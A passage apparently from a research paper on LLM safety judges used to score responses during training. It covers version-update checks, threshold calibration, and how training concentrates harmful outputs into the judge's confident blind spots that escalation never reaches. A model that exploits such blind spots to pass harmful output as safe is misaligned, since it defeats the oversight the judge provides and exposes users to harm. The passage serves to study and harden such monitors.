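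4. Have people check a sample of late training responses.

After a version update, they repeat the second and third stages and check that the old threshold still meets its accuracy target. A completely new judge has to go through all four stages.

When JEV moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 labelled items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items, depending on the dataset. Of 267 harmful responses, the old version had confidently passed 30 as safe, and the new one passed 29. The high agreement meant that the update had preserved this weakness. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86, but the change depended on one or two of 100 calibration items. Lee and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.93 because it still met the target.

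Under the probability reward, the amount of harmful output that JEV confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, but in most of them it became a larger share of the harmful output that remained. Faults the judge could detect disappeared faster than those it missed. When Lee and colleagues rounded the probability reward to 0 or 1, the amount of confidently passed harmful output rose in both runs. Escalation offers little protection here, because confident verdicts never reach the second judge. Of ten confidently passed responses that people had labelled harmful, GPT-4o mini caught none, and the other LLM judges caught at most one.

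These verdicts are wrong rather than missing, but the procedure also works for a judge that writes text. After an update, a developer should run the stored responses through the new version and compare refusals, parse failures and verdict-token mass as well as verdicts. If the old version failed on 1% of responses and the new one fails on 5%, the two could still agree on 99% of the responses they both judged, even though the share of groups of eight with at least one lost verdict has risen from 8% to 34%.
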